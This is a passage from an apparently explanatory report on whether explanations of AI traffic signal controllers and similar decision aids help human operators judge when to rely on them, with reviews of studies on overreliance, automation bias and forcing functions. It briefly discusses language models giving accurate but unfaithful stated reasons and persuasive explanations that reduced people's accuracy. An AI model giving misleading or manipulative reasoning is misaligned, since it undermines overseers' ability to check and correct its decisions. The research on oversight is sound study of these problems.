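2. For each different action drawn, the simulator runs forward by one decision, or five seconds, to produce the state that would follow.
3. SPOT repeats this from every new state until the tree is three decisions deep.
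4. It picks out two paths. One follows the most frequently drawn action at every level. The other starts with the second most frequent action and then follows the likeliest continuation.
5. It compares trends along the two paths in queues, traffic density, rewards, the controller's confidence, and the controller's estimates of how good each state and action is. After it discards weak trends, each aspect counts as a vote for one path.
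6. It adds up the votes and prints TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE with a short paragraph of reasons. If the label is INTERVENE, it also names the phase it prefers.

With four phases, the tree contains at most 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated states and reaches 15 seconds into the future. Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough draws, the most frequent action will be the one the policy ranks highest. So the tree accurately shows what the controller would do, but not what inside the network led to that ranking.

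The alternative path is also the controller's second choice, which may not be the best one available. A controller that gives a wrong phase a very high probability may not produce an alternative at all. If the policy gives the right phase a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of 100 draws will include it.

For controllers that produce only Q-values, SPOT makes the probability of each action proportional to e^Q, so the probabilities depend on the units of the reward. In the opening example, switching scored about −19.4 and keeping the green about −20.6, so a little over three-quarters of the draws would be for switching. If the reward were measured in vehicle-seconds instead of vehicles, every value would be five times as large. The controller would make the same decisions, but there would be about a four-in-five chance that none of 100 draws were for keeping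 the green.

The labels also depend on cut-offs. SPOT treats a change along a path as negligible if less than 20 per cent of the controller's value for the current state, and as large if more than 60 per cent. This controller's reward is the change in waiting time, so the value could be close to zero in steady traffic, and a trivial fluctuation would then count as large.

### The blocked lane

Gozlan and Goldman tested SPOT on a simulated four-way junction. Ten minutes into the run, they placed a stationary vehicle in the northbound lane, upstream of sensor range, and left it there for ten minutes. The queue behind it went undetected, so the controller's data continued to show light traffic. SHAP attributed the controller's choice to those readings and gave no sign of a problem. At step 122, the controller strongly favoured keeping the current phase, but SPOT printed INTERVENE and recommended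 a different phase that it predicted would reduce waiting.

Every state in SPOT's tree uses the same sensor readings that missed the accident, and Gozlan and Goldman acknowledge that the blocked lane appears to have light traffic at every depth, so it does not follow that SPOT detected the accident itself. They write that it picks up the accident's later effects instead. Those effects could reach the tree only through the simulator, for example if the blocked cars added to the waiting time in the reward, and the simulator had to contain the stationary vehicle for that to happen.

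The paper is not explicit about whether SPOT started from a copy of the running simulation, with the stationary vehicle included. If it did, it had information that a real control room would lack. A city's simulator would contain an accident only after someone had reported it, and by then the operator wouldn't need SPOT to discover it. If SPOT instead rebuilt the junction from sensor readings, its simulator contained no accident, and the warning must have had some other cause. Either way, the test does not show that SPOT can reveal an unreported accident.

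The timing adds to the doubt, because the warning came only ten seconds after the blockage began at step 120, and the tree's prediction covered just the next 15 seconds. Little congestion can build up behind one stopped vehicle in that time. At step 172, more than four minutes into the blockage, SPOT printed TRUST. The controller may have chosen the best phase available, so this output may have been correct, but an operator would not have learned of the accident from it.

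As argued earlier, INTERVENE is useful evidence only if it appears more often when something is wrong. The paper presents one INTERVENE and one TRUST, both from the accident period, and does not report how often either appears in ordinary traffic. Running the same ten minutes without the stationary vehicle would have been a simple check. The comparison with SHAP is uneven because SHAP had only the sensor readings, while SPOT also had a simulator.

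No study has tested SPOT with operators. Gozlan and Goldman plan user studies, which will have to account for the pace of the explanations, because the controller makes a new decision every five seconds and each comes with a paragraph to read.

SPOT looks more promising for disruptions that the city already knows about. Before a bridge closes, an engineer could add the closure to the simulator and look for moments when the controller's choice does much worse than the alternative. The engineer would have plenty of time to read the output. For an unreported accident, operators would do better to compare forecasts with the traffic that arrives, as described earlier.

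### Reasons written by a language model

Some researchers now use large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, to choose the signal phase. Liao and colleagues note that these controllers, unlike other neural controllers, can produce a detailed justification for every decision. They also warn that the models can be too slow for real-time control, need a lot of computing power, and produce reasoning that varies in accuracy and consistency.

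A model's stated reasoning can be accurate without being faithful. "Eight cars are approaching from the north, so the green should continue" may describe the road correctly without explaining why the model chose that phase. The choice might have depended on the order in which the input listed the phases, which the text would not show. If the model writes its reasoning before it chooses, the reasoning becomes part of its input and can affect the choice, but other factors may also affect the choice.

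Engineers can test a stated reason by changing the model's input. If they give it the same situation with no cars approaching instead of eight and the decision stays the same, the eight cars probably weren't the reason. They could also list the phases in a different order, which should not affect the decision. Such tests need many cases, and they can reveal only the influences that someone thought to test.

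A language model could also describe another controller's decisions. Any reason it writes is a guess if it receives only the sensor readings and the chosen phase. If the controller uses a readable formula and the model receives its terms, the model only has to put them into words, and other software can check the numbers. For a routine message, though, a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers would work as well and could not invent a reason.

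### Whether people can use the explanations

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning seldom test their explanations on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, add that the studies that do involve people often just ask them how well they understood or how confident they felt. They call for tests with right and wrong answers, such as asking people to predict the next action, identify the goal, or say what would have changed the decision. They also suggest recording how long people take, but warn that this measure is noisy.

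Each test has weaknesses. People may easily guess the next action without any explanation, and on a signal with four phases even a random guess has a one-in-four chance of being right. Someone who can predict every green may still not know what the controller is optimizing over the whole morning.

Towers and colleagues therefore tested whether people could identify a goal. They trained four versions of software that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They recruited 100 people online, showed them explanations of the software's decisions, and asked which goal it had been trained for. Guessing would give 25 per cent correct answers.

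| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the software expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image marking what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only people who watched the video did clearly better than guessing for every goal. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the version whose goal was to lose, which people identified 50.5 per cent of the time because its rewards were negative. People who read the next action rated their understanding almost as highly as people who watched the video, but they did little better than chance. Only 10 of their 48 "very confident" answers were right.

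The marked image is the closest of the four to feature attribution, and with it the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks rely on different features for a given goal. A traffic operator who sees that the queue contributed 7 of 10 points might similarly conclude that the controller is rewarded for shortening queues, when its reward is the number of vehicles it lets through.

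The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on a survey about a video game, and some said that the explanations or the task confused them. An operator who has watched the same junction for years would probably do better. The operator would also know the city's stated objective, but the controller may have learned a different one. Liao and colleagues point out that developers often train signal controllers to reduce queues at each junction, while public agencies judge them by measures such as average travel time across the network.

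The video's success suggests showing operators what the controller did on similar mornings and what happened next. A city could test this by repeating the experiment with its own junctions. It could train one controller to reduce stops, another to reduce vehicle delay and a third to reduce passenger delay, then ask operators which one is running. If operators can't use the explanation on the screen to tell the vehicle-delay controller from the passenger-delay controller, it is unlikely to help them notice when the signals are holding up buses.

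## Trust, overreliance and underreliance

Some people in the Ms. Pac-Man experiment felt that they understood software whose goal they couldn't identify. Similarly, operators' trust in a controller may not match their reliance on it. *Trust* is an attitude, the belief that the system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. *Reliance* is their behaviour, meaning whether they accept the controller's decision or override it.

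### Why a questionnaire can't measure reliance

Researchers often measure trust by asking people how strongly they agree with statements such as "I trust the system". The answers don't show what they will do at the controls. An operator may distrust a controller but leave it running because nobody could run sixty junctions by hand. Another may trust it but override it every Saturday because the police want a longer green near the stadium. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) add that people may trust a system just because it agrees with them, without assessing its advice.

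Counting overrides is useful because it records operators' behaviour, but a low count is good only if the controller is right. A city therefore needs to measure both *overreliance*, the share of the controller's wrong decisions that the operator accepts, and *underreliance*, the share of its right decisions that the operator rejects.

In an invented example, operators review a controller's behaviour over 100 quarter-hours, first with an old display and then with a more persuasive one. The controller is right in 80 of them and wrong in 20. As in the earlier traffic example, each accepted fault adds 40 vehicle-hours of delay and each needless override adds 10.

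| Measure | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Right decisions accepted, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong decisions accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Agreement with the controller | 78% | 90% |
| Underreliance | 10% | 5% |
| Overreliance | 30% | 70% |
| Correct judgements, out of 100 | 86 | 82 |
| Delay caused by mistakes (vehicle-hours) | 320 | 600 |

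Trust and agreement rise, and needless overrides fall by half. But operators let through more than twice as many faults, and the delay from their mistakes nearly doubles. A supplier who only surveyed the operators and counted their overrides would see only improvement. Eight of the experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI. That figure can mislead in the same way unless the error rates are reported with it.

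Someone who accepts good advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway, so the two error rates don't show whether the advice changed the decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore included a version in which people decided first, saw the advice, and could then change their minds. This lets researchers count how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

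That method suits software that gives advice, but a signal controller acts without waiting for the operator's first opinion. The operator accepts its decision by doing nothing. The override log is the same whether the operator checked the camera and agreed or was on the phone and didn't look. To distinguish the two, a city would also have to record which cameras and screens the operator opened.

### How a good record can lead to a missed fault

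If a controller runs well for months and every check finds nothing, the operator checks less often. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the "automation conundrum", in which people pay less attention to automation as it becomes more reliable, and so become less able to step in when it fails.

Checking less can be reasonable when faults are rare. If a check always reveals a fault and overriding a faulty controller saves 40 vehicle-hours, each check saves 0.4 vehicle-hours on average when 1 per cent of quarter-hours are faulty. When only 0.1 per cent are faulty, the average falls to 0.04 vehicle-hours, and an operator with other work should probably do that work instead.

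The city may still be better off with the second, more reliable controller. Suppose that over 10,000 quarter-hours operators catch 60 of the first controller's 100 faults but only 3 of the second's 10. Overreliance, measured as the share of faults missed, rises from 40 to 70 per cent, but the number missed falls from 40 to 7. The second controller would be the worse choice only if each of its missed faults did about six times as much harm, which is possible if the faults that remain are the unusual ones.

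*Automation bias* is a separate problem, in which the operator does respond to the software but tends to follow its cue instead of checking other information. For instance, a screen shows a queue from the north, and the operator accepts the long green without opening the camera that would show an empty road. Raees and Papangelis cite research suggesting that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits. They rely less blindly on AI to keep an email to their boss professional than to judge the mood of a tweet. If this is right, automation bias should be worst in routine decisions that seem to matter little, such as a single green light.

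An operator who has stopped following the traffic also loses situation awareness and needs time to recover it. Saghafian and colleagues cite a finding that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. A signal controller that decides every five seconds would make five more decisions in that time.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge connected these problems in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. The software also takes over the routine work that used to maintain people's skills and their feel for the process. When it fails, the operator faces an unusually difficult situation with little recent practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation can make the operator's skill more important, although designers often hoped to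 need less of it.

### The lumberjack dispute

More automation is expected to improve performance and reduce workload while the software works, but to make performance worse when it fails. Some human-factors researchers call this trade-off the *lumberjack effect*, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this prediction in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). Their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies had found all the expected changes, including a loss of situation awareness.

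Most of those studies used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning listed the four that didn't, along with a nuclear experiment of their own, and found little sign of the trade-off. Four of the five measured situation awareness. In three of these it had no relation to the amount of automation, and in the nuclear experiment it improved as automation increased. The most important prediction is about performance after the automation fails, and only one of the five, a study of air traffic controllers, reported this. It found no effect, but a single result is weak evidence.

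*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) later reported a fuller test. Expert operators in a full-scope nuclear simulator carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief system, both manually and with the help of software at three increasing degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with failures, and their measured situation awareness again improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

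Wickens and colleagues disagreed on several grounds. Their most serious objection is that the failure was in the plant, not the software. A valve stuck while the software went on working, so the experiment showed how well crews handled a plant failure with the software's help. The traffic equivalent would be testing operators with a lorry broken down at a junction while the controller works normally, which is different from testing them with a stuck detector that misleads the controller.

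Wickens and colleagues also objected to the measure of awareness, because crews were asked how important each plant reading was, not its current value. A traffic operator may know that the queue on the bridge matters without knowing that it has just reached the junction. The experiment also didn't measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures, and eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference. As predicted, crews tended to report feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance hadn't changed.

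The nuclear experiment is still useful evidence that automation doesn't have to leave professionals unable to respond when something other than the automation fails. It can't show whether they would notice an error in the automation itself, which is the harder problem for traffic operators.

### Rail signallers who work alongside the software

British railways have used Automatic Route Setting (ARS) for decades. It reads the timetable, sets routes for trains and decides which late train goes first. A signaller monitors ARS and can switch it off, block it on one section of track, or set a route before it does. ARS does not show in advance which route it will choose.

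Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed 21 signallers at eight workstations in four control centres. Each signaller had at least five years' experience with ARS. In 24 sessions of 90 minutes each, an observer recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. The signallers then filled in a trust questionnaire.

The signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral, and three strongly disagreed with the statement "I trust ARS". Yet a signaller chose not to use it in only one of the 24 sessions. Predicting reliance from the questionnaire would have greatly overestimated how many of them would switch it off.

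On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of their time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent in what Balfe and colleagues call quiet time, such as chatting or making tea. Interventions took about eight seconds each, which works out to roughly 60 in 90 minutes. Quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 per cent across individuals, although those on the same workstation faced nearly identical traffic.

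These signallers still watched the software despite their long experience with it. None left the desk for three minutes or more, and trust ratings did not differ between those who monitored a lot and those who monitored little. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to believe that ARS was correct when they were unsure, which gives some support to the prediction about reduced checking. Having an observer present may also have kept the signallers more alert than usual.

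Signallers who intervened less gave higher ratings for overall trust and for understanding how ARS worked and why it made its decisions, but they rated its competence no differently. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more in real control rooms, where the automation is already reliable and staff are well trained, than in laboratories. The evidence is modest because some groups had only five people and the study made 57 comparisons, covering 19 statements for each of three kinds of activity. At the usual 5 per cent level, about three comparisons would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, so there is probably a real pattern, but any single result could be due to chance.

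It is also unclear who relied on ARS appropriately, because Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse of the automation without assessing whether each one was right. A signaller who prevents a delay by setting a route early is not underrelying on ARS. One signaller intervened far more in one session than in another on the same workstation, though both days reportedly ran smoothly, so a fixed attitude can't fully explain the interventions.

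The study supports Bainbridge's argument that automation helps least when operators need it most. All the signallers agreed that ARS worked well in normal conditions, but they strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Bainbridge's warning about lack of practice fits the signallers less well, because people who intervene 60 times in 90 minutes get plenty of practice, although no one measured their manual skill. The warning probably applies better to a traffic operator whose sixty junctions run automatically, and who may go a whole shift without touching one.

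Operators can feel that they understand the automation when they don't. Rail Engineer describes an investigation into an accident at a British level crossing near Witham station. After train drivers complained that signals cleared late, staff used the "non-stopping" setting for trains that were due to stop at the station. Signallers did not know how this changed the crossing's warning time.

### Why traffic agencies switched adaptive signals off

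The closest evidence from traffic is a 2010 survey of agencies with adaptive signals, published by the National Academies. These systems mostly predate learned controllers, but some agencies complained of a "black box" whose behaviour they found hard to explain. Others reported that the signals skipped phases.

The few agencies that had switched their systems off gave no direct support to the idea that opacity led them to reject automation. They named poorly placed detectors, hardware and software faults, a lack of benefit, and incompatibility with the signals on motorway slip roads. One set of reasons combined budget cuts, staff changes and construction work that removed many detectors. However, the answers gave little detail, and an agency that couldn't explain its signals might well have recorded the trouble as an "operational problem".

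Some of these shutdowns were probably good decisions rather than signs of distrust. An adaptive controller that has lost its detectors can't adapt, so returning to ordinary actuated control would be sensible and wouldn't count as underreliance.

About 73 per cent of the agencies surveyed would have installed the same system again. Among those with 50 or more adaptive junctions it was about 90 per cent, and among those with fewer it was 47 per cent. According to the survey, the gap arose because the larger agencies had more resources and expertise and got more attention from suppliers. So a city may abandon a controller because it can't afford the staff to run it, whatever its operators think of the controller's decisions.

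The same survey found signs of overreliance by whole organisations. Sixty per cent of agencies lacked the staff to operate and maintain their systems fully, according to the National Academies' chapter on training and staffing. If an agency has neither expertise nor money for consultants, its system can go into a "hibernating mode", in which it keeps running while its performance slowly declines. The city still relies on the controller every day, though no operator has decided to trust it. One agency noted that it couldn't identify a failed camera unless it watched the junction all the time.

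Only 18 per cent of agencies called the working principles of their systems difficult. According to the survey, the rest probably understood them less well than this figure suggests, because some reported problems that pointed to a lack of basic knowledge. Suppliers typically taught general principles and everyday operation, so users rarely saw the difficult parts. Bainbridge worried about people losing skills, but many of these agencies may never have acquired them.

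### Dispatchers who did not follow the alert

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial of reliance on AI in a working emergency control room in Copenhagen. Software analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, whether the patient's heart had stopped. When it identified a possible arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher saw an alert. Dispatchers who heeded an alert were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately.

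Across all the calls it processed, the software recognised 85 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5 per cent for dispatchers, but its alerts barely changed what dispatchers did. In the main analysis of 654 confirmed arrests that the software had identified, dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 93.1 per cent and those who didn't recognised 90.5 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared, and the others did so an average of 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

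In a trial of machine-learning alerts for cardiac arrest, emergency dispatchers missed 22 of 318 arrests despite an alert on the main screen, an underreliance rate of about 7 per cent. Automation bias would produce the opposite error, so it can't be a universal response to automated cues. The trial provides little evidence about overreliance because its main analysis excluded calls with false alerts.

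The result also does not prove that the alert was useless. Blomberg and colleagues planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but the group without the alert already recognised 90.5 per cent of arrests, so the alert could add at most 9.5 points. A standard calculation from their figures gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better. At the upper end, the alert would have prevented most of the misses.

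False alarms are one plausible reason for the weak response. About 82 per cent of the alerts were false, and similar records led students to ignore alarms in the chemical-plant experiments. The tool also did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher in the middle of a call could not quickly tell which words had triggered one. The trial did not test either reason.

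Whether dispatchers should have obeyed every alert depends on the intervention threshold, or how many extra ambulances are worth sending to catch one more arrest. In the two groups together, full compliance would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances as part of a full cardiac-arrest response, or about 28 for each additional arrest. With a life at stake, that may be worthwhile when ambulances are available, but not when other patients are waiting for them. A traffic operator would have much less reason to comply with a similar alert if ignoring it risked only a few minutes' delay.

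### Whether explanations reduce overreliance

If the dispatchers relied too little on the advice partly because it came without an explanation, adding one might help. Overreliance is harder to reduce this way, because an explanation can also make wrong advice more convincing.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested this in a simulated policing task with 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public. Participants read investigation notes and chose which of several hotspots on a map the police should patrol. An AI assistant then recommended a hotspot with no explanation, a text explanation, a picture, or both, and participants made their final choice. Each participant did this eight times, and the assistant was right in four.

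Officers who saw explanations combining text and a picture gave an average trust rating of 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers, but they did not make better decisions. The difference in trust is only weak evidence of an effect, because just 12 officers were divided among four conditions. In the larger public group, explanations did not affect trust ratings, although people rated the picture and the combination as more useful than no explanation. No form of explanation improved any measure of appropriate trust in either group.

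The officers chose correctly about four times out of eight, and the public about three. Accepting every recommendation would have scored four, and always following the investigation notes would have scored five. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they went with the assistant because checking whether it was right took too much effort. This is automation bias, which the unclear explanations seem to have encouraged.

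However, the task gave explanations little chance to succeed. The researchers decided which hotspot counted as correct, since nobody can establish the true answer in real policing. Participants learned their score only at the end. An explanation might list the percentage that crime history or geography contributed to the recommendation, but it isn't clear that these figures looked any different when the assistant was wrong. One retired officer, quoted in the paper's title, raised the more basic objection that no explanation can justify trust in a biased system.

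Earlier experiments had given conflicting results. Mehrotra and colleagues cite one by Yang and others in which visual explanations helped people use a classifier's recommendations appropriately, and one by Bertrand and others in which explanations based on input features did not. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) helped show why the results might differ. In its third experiment, an AI system proposed routes, and its wrong routes passed through walls. One explanation stopped after the route crossed a wall, and another highlighted the crossing in blue. People overrelied on the system less when the explanation made the mistake more obvious. With 85 people in each condition, the researchers found no lower limit to overreliance.

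This is the best case for explanations, but it is also an easy one, because anyone can see that a route shouldn't go through a wall. An operator could just as easily check a count of approaching cars against the camera image beside it, but not a list of Shapley shares.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI), found that people did better with explained AI advice than with no help. But most of that benefit seems to come from the advice itself, because adding explanations improved performance only slightly on average. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

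Haag measured task performance, which can improve slightly without any change in overreliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Written explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points with combined advice and by 3.8 points with advice broken into parts. However, their effect on acceptance did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice, and according to the paper, the results should not be taken as evidence that the explanations helped people tell the two apart. In the transparency experiment with uninhabited vehicles, overall results also improved with no sign that people caught more of the mistakes.

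Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compared several ways of calculating the Shapley values described earlier. None reliably made analysts more accurate, but some made them more confident. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 per cent of people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was lower among those who read explanations a language model had written to be highly persuasive. A city that lets a language model describe its controller's decisions should therefore treat it as a warning sign if operators find the text convincing.

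The effect of explanations also varies between people. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of the individual prediction reduced overreliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who do. Perhaps the second group used the explanation to justify the wrong answer. An average across a control room could hide opposite effects on different operators.

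Feedback may explain many of the differences between good and bad results. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments to see when people and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations were associated with better joint results in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right, and with worse joint results in studies that didn't. Other differences between the studies may account for this pattern. But feedback is a plausible cause, because people can learn which explanations accompany mistakes only if they find out about the mistakes.

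Traffic operators seldom find out whether they were right to override the controller. Even when they override a long green and the queue clears, they can't see what would have happened had they left it alone.

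## Display and working practices meant to prevent overreliance

Operators seldom learn which of their decisions were mistakes, so designers try to prevent mistakes through the display and the working routine. A practice that only makes operators more suspicious would replace overreliance with underreliance. In the experiment on written explanations, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reported overrides in 30.5 per cent of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. Researchers and engineers have proposed at least eight practices, but have tested few of them on control-room operators.

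### Judging before seeing the advice

People who see a recommendation first tend to adjust from it instead of forming a judgment from scratch, which psychologists call anchoring. If operators have to commit to a judgment before the recommendation appears, they must look at the evidence first. Researchers call a step like this a *cognitive forcing function*.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately if they decide before seeing an AI's verdict. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases from witness statements. In one case, a supposed AI system gave a wrong verdict that contradicted the witnesses. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's verdict, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the verdict first. The people who had judged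 first were then shown the AI's verdict and could confirm or change their own, after which only 43.2 per cent were right. The figure for the other group at the same step was 34.2 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, also found no lasting advantage to judging first.

In the first experiment, participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Of those who judged wrongly, 67 chose "medium" and 25 agreed with the AI. A traffic operator might compromise in the same way by leaving a questionable controller running for now. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else.

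Other evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which forcing steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. It also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such steps did not reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. People often find the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

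Committing first can also make people stubborn. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that the longer people spent on their own decision, the less likely they were to change it in response to the AI. In a small analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch to the AI's, after accounting for whether the AI was right. Keeping their first answer protects people from wrong advice but also means they reject some correct advice.

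At a signal desk, this practice suits alerts better than individual green lights. When an alert fires, the operator could see the camera view and decide whether to override before the screen shows the controller's reasons. At 15 seconds each, the 337 alerts a day in the earlier sixty-junction example would take about 84 minutes of staff time.

### Showing reasons for and against

An explanation that only defends a decision gives the operator no counterarguments to weigh. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared one-sided and two-sided explanations of a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and could follow an explanation but rarely solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and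 earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions: the answer alone, the answer with the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), with a summary of that trace, with an argument for the answer, or with arguments for and against it. *False trust* is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. The last column shows d′, calculated from the acceptance rates using the formula given earlier.

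| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

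In Palod and colleagues' study, people who read the two-sided explanation and people who read the full trace were about equally good at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People who read the summary also did better than those who saw nothing. The paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved this ability is therefore stronger than its figures support. The two-sided explanation differed from the trace in making people more cautious, so they accepted fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

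The samples are also small, with roughly 100 judgements of wrong answers in each condition. Participants accepted wrong answers about 7 percentage points less often with the two-sided explanation than when shown nothing, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 21 points less to 7 points more, even if every judgement is treated as independent.

The ratings of the one-sided argument are a good reason to be cautious about relying on operators' opinions of a display. People called the argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, the highest rate, although a different model had written it afterwards. They called the full trace, which came from the model that gave the answer, helpful in 56.5 per cent.

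Two-sided explanations may suit experts less well. When participants said they already knew the answer, they judged 80 per cent of the AI's answers correctly with no explanation and 61.5 per cent with arguments on both sides. These percentages probably rest on few responses, since the researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve. Still, an operator who knows a junction well may be more like the participants who said they knew the answer than like the others.

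Some designers would go further and show the evidence without any recommendation. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate how likely it was that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Showing them evidence for and against did not make their estimates significantly more accurate, and it added 10 to 16 seconds to decisions that took 41 seconds without help. Kornowicz also cites an experiment by Le and others on house prices, in which this approach improved decisions without slowing them.

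Recommendations can change the kind of mistakes people make even when overall accuracy stays about the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a theme ran through a set of words. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, and those who saw only a recommendation took 28.9. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Knowing more about the task did not prevent this. *Deciphering automation transparency* found that recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate but left people less able to notice when the system's information was wrong.

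A signal display could put "For: 8 cars approaching, saves 320 vehicle-seconds" next to "Against: count comes from one detector; late bus waiting on east–west road". The "Against" column should draw on cameras and bus tracking, because objections based on the controller's own data would repeat its errors. If reading both columns takes an extra 10 to 16 seconds, as in Kornowicz's experiment, 337 alerts a day would add 56 to 90 minutes of work.

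### Explaining only on request

Hiding the reasons until the operator asks for them would save most of that time. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight air traffic controllers, and several liked the idea. One proposed a "Why?" button that would highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Others wanted to switch explanations on and off, seeing a few keywords during live work and more detail when they replayed the traffic later.

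The interviewees imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. All eight would accept the proposal if it matched their own plan, and seven said they would then need no explanation. The eighth wanted one available for situations that weren't urgent. Even if they disagreed with the proposal, only half said they would need an explanation. One said they mostly had no use for the reasons after rejecting advice.

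Agreement between an operator and an AI controller is reassuring only if their judgements have separate sources. Suppose a signal controller makes ten wrong decisions, and the operator, reading the same faulty detector count, makes the same mistake in six of them. If the operator asks for reasons only after a disagreement, they will never see an explanation of those six. The interviews don't show how often this would happen, but Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted an AI system's triage advice more when it matched their own judgement.

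People also do not always ask for evidence when they have a reason to. In Kornowicz's experiment, 91 people could open the evidence with a button. They made only four decisions, and each affected their pay, but 57 of the 91 opened the evidence every time and the rest did not.

Showing the explanation automatically would not necessarily solve the problem. If a detector is stuck, the explanation will cite the same false queue that misled the operator. The explanation may also draw the operator's attention away from better evidence. In an eye-tracking study of staff scheduling, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that people looked more at the explanations and less at the shift plan they were judging, but their acceptance rate did not change significantly. The paper concludes that the explanations replaced independent checking.

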